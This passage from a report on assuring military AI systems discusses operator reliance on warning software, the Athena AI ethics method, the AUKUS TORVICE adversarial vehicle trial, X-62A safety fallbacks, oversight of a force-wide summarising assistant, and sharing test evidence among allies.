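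The usefulness of a warning system depends heavily on how operators respond to it. Suppose an operator working alone notices 90 of every 100 protected people, and the software detects 92. If the operator keeps looking just as carefully and the two make unrelated mistakes, together they will miss fewer than 1 in 100 (0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008). If the operator stops looking and waits for a warning, they will miss 8 in 100. Testing the classifier alone wouldn't show which will happen. Operators also need to learn that the absence of a warning doesn't make a target lawful.

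Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, write that Australia had not yet adopted an AI governance framework for its defence organisation. The ethics method behind Athena was a technical report with practical tools. The paper recommends building legal and ethical requirements into how the organisation buys AI. Kate Devitt co-wrote the method, the case study and this assessment, so the three are not independent endorsements.

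### Attacking robotic vehicles in South Australia

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, tested robotic ground vehicles at the Cultana Training Area from 4 September to 5 October 2023, according to Savage (2024). The trial, called TORVICE, was meant to find and fix vulnerabilities in the vehicles and their sensors. It followed a first AUKUS trial of AI and autonomy in Britain that April.

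The autonomous vehicles in the AUKUS trial came from Britain and the United States. Australian scientists acted as the enemy, attacking the vehicles with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with their positioning and timing systems, as DefenseMirror's *AUKUS Tests AI in Autonomous Vehicles to Defeat Electronic Warfare, Laser* (2024) reports. Guy Powell, the trial's technical authority at Dstl, told Australian Defence Magazine that the countries needed to understand "how robust these systems are when subject to attack".

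This division of work helps because a team that attacks its own vehicle knows how the vehicle is supposed to work and may avoid attacks that would embarrass colleagues. Scientists from another country have less reason to hold back. They also produce findings that are more useful to the vehicle's owner because, like an enemy, they don't share the designer's assumptions.

The trial shows that allies have used adversarial testing together. The public announcements describe its purpose and methods, but not how many attacks succeeded or whether anyone fixed the weaknesses. The Engineer's *UK armed forces test AI and autonomous systems* reports that in December 2023, after the trial but before it became public, AUKUS ministers said they intended to bring resilient autonomous technology into national programmes in 2024. The trial's results may have influenced that plan, or the plan may have come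 first.

### What the projects have in common

The projects support different practices, and to different degrees.

| Practice | Project | Level | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that keeps an aircraft within set limits | X-62A, 2024 | Measured | How well it works over many flights with an AI in control |
| Safety trips and a safety pilot | X-62A | Used | How often the trips intervened in the dogfights |
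| Numerical criteria for entering flight tests | X-62A, Shield AI | Used | How the agents scored |
| Testers who help to develop the AI | X-62A, Have Remy | Used | Whether the agents would have been worse without them |
| Early legal review and a risk matrix with named owners | Athena AI | Used | Whether they prevented errors |
| Attacks by an ally's scientists | TORVICE | Used | How many attacks succeeded |

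The X-62A and Athena teams both brought in outside experts while they could still change the design. CNAS recommends that operators also work alongside developers early in a programme, because late changes cost more. The pilots' advice about closing speed is a good example, since engineers could act on it between flights. But people who helped shape an agent may be reluctant to fail it. The Have Remy students chose the scenario and guided the AI's development, which made them well placed to find faults but less suitable as its final judges. A programme that follows their example needs other testers for the acceptance test.

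The X-62A team also had a fallback that didn't depend on the AI, in the form of a safety trip. Athena's equivalent is a human who decides whether to attack. This is a weaker fallback because an operator, unlike a safety trip, may come to rely on the software.

Shared test environments let different organisations compare results. Several groups could install agents on the X-62A and test them under the same rules. A shared environment can also cause every group to miss the same problem, as the missing structural limits showed.

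The Test Pilot School owns the X-62A programme and can decide what flies. Athena's risk matrix lists a named person for each risk, though Roberson and colleagues hold the system's human users responsible for the final decision. Three governments shared the TORVICE trial, so each presumably remained responsible for fixing its own vehicles.

None of this proves that the four features caused the projects' success. Organisations rarely publicise projects that go badly, and there is no similar aircraft programme without these features to compare them with. The case for an independent fallback is strongest, because one can explain exactly how a safety trip would prevent a crash, and pilots have tested the newer software limits directly.

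### Commercial software used across a force

Much of what made the X-62A safe to test would be missing if a ministry bought an AI assistant that summarises intelligence reports and gave it to 20,000 staff.

The supplier built the assistant for many customers, so military testers would arrive too late to influence its training. They could still influence how the force uses it, for example by choosing which tasks it may do and designing the screen that shows its sources. They would have to repeat some of this work whenever the supplier released a new version.

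Replacing the safety pilot would be the hardest part. If each user asked for 10 summaries a day, the assistant would produce 200,000 a day. At two minutes each, checking them all would take more than 800 people working eight-hour days. Two people could check a random sample of 400. If 1 per cent of the summaries had serious errors, the sample would contain about 4 of the day's 2,000 faulty summaries. Samples of this size, collected over a few weeks, would be enough to estimate the error rate, but almost all the faulty summaries would still reach users.

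Automatic limits wouldn't help much with this problem because, while an instrument can measure altitude, none can measure whether a summary has left out the one report that mattered. Limits would work better on the assistant's actions. Conventional software could prevent it from sending an order or changing a target list, much as the X-62A's software keeps the aircraft above a minimum altitude. The ministry should probably give the assistant such powers last, and only where it can state a limit that a machine can check.

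A shared test environment would be easier to provide. A central team could maintain a set of realistic reports and run every new version on them, sparing each unit the expense. Units would need to add their own material, because good summaries of supply reports don't show that the assistant understands intercepted radio messages. The converted F-16s are easier to compare with each other, because they are the same type of aircraft and still carry a pilot.

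Ownership would also be divided, since the supplier controls the model, a central office controls the contract, and each unit controls how its staff use the assistant. One workable arrangement would give a central owner the power to withdraw a version everywhere and let unit commanders restrict its use locally. The ministry could test this in an exercise by announcing a serious fault in the morning and counting how many people were still using the faulty version that evening.

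In *The AI Test Force*, Valpiani told Prince that the X-62A can be used to test software "that may perform poorly" without really endangering anyone. Office software has no obvious test range, but a ministry could create something similar by first introducing an AI assistant at one headquarters, where staff continue to write their own summaries. Once the whole force uses the assistant, few people may still write summaries unaided, which would leave the ministry without a fallback or a basis for comparison.

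### Sharing assurance evidence among allies

Devitt and Copeland expected AUKUS to lead its members to share more data and AI, and to align their rules on both more closely. Joint trials such as TORVICE are the easiest way to start, because the allies can all watch the same test. Relying on a test that another ally carried out alone is harder.

Classification is the first obstacle to sharing test evidence with allies. The public knows that the X-62A's safety pilots didn't have to intervene, but how well its agents fought is classified, and an ally without access to those results would know no more than the public. A complete report on TORVICE would show readers how to disable British and American vehicles. Officials also can't solve this by giving an ally the model to test, because a model trained on secret data is usually secret too.

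A system's owner could still tell allies the claim, the version, the test conditions and the result, while withholding the details of failures. It could also share the test method, so that allies could apply it to their own data. Engineers from different organisations have installed agents on the X-62A through a common interface, so allies could perhaps also test their agents side by side without exchanging training data.

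Legal duties also differ. Article 36 binds Australia and Britain. The United States signed but never ratified the protocol that contains it, and reviews weapons under its own policy. All three may want the same error rates, but their lawyers can disagree about what those rates permit.

Athena's warning that a person can't be attacked combines an observation with a legal judgement, and its designers also took account of rules of engagement, which vary between countries and operations. An ally that adopted the system would have to check that its own lawyers agreed with every rule behind the warnings. An output that reported only the observation, such as "red cross visible, 80 per cent confidence", would be easier to share, because each country could apply its own rules to it.

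Allies also have good reasons to doubt one another's test results. The other country may have tested an earlier version, in different weather, with better-trained operators. British policy also formally requires satisfying a RAISO. Habit matters too, since even services within the American military often repeat one another's security reviews.

An ally can check a test result without repeating the whole test. Suppose the American navy reports that a ship recogniser mislabelled 10 warships in 1,000 encounters, and the Royal Navy wants to know whether this error rate holds in British waters. It could run 150 encounters and agree beforehand to reject the American figure if the model made five or more errors. If the true error rate were still 1 per cent, the Royal Navy would wrongly reject the figure less than 2 per cent of the time. If the rate had risen to 5 per cent, it would correctly reject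 the figure about 87 per cent of the time.

The Royal Navy would run 850 fewer encounters, but the check would often miss a smaller rise, such as from 1 to 2 per cent. The navy would also need the American test plan, the exact version of the model and the rules for counting an error. An American programme office could agree in its original contract to release those three items to allies, even if it kept every image secret.
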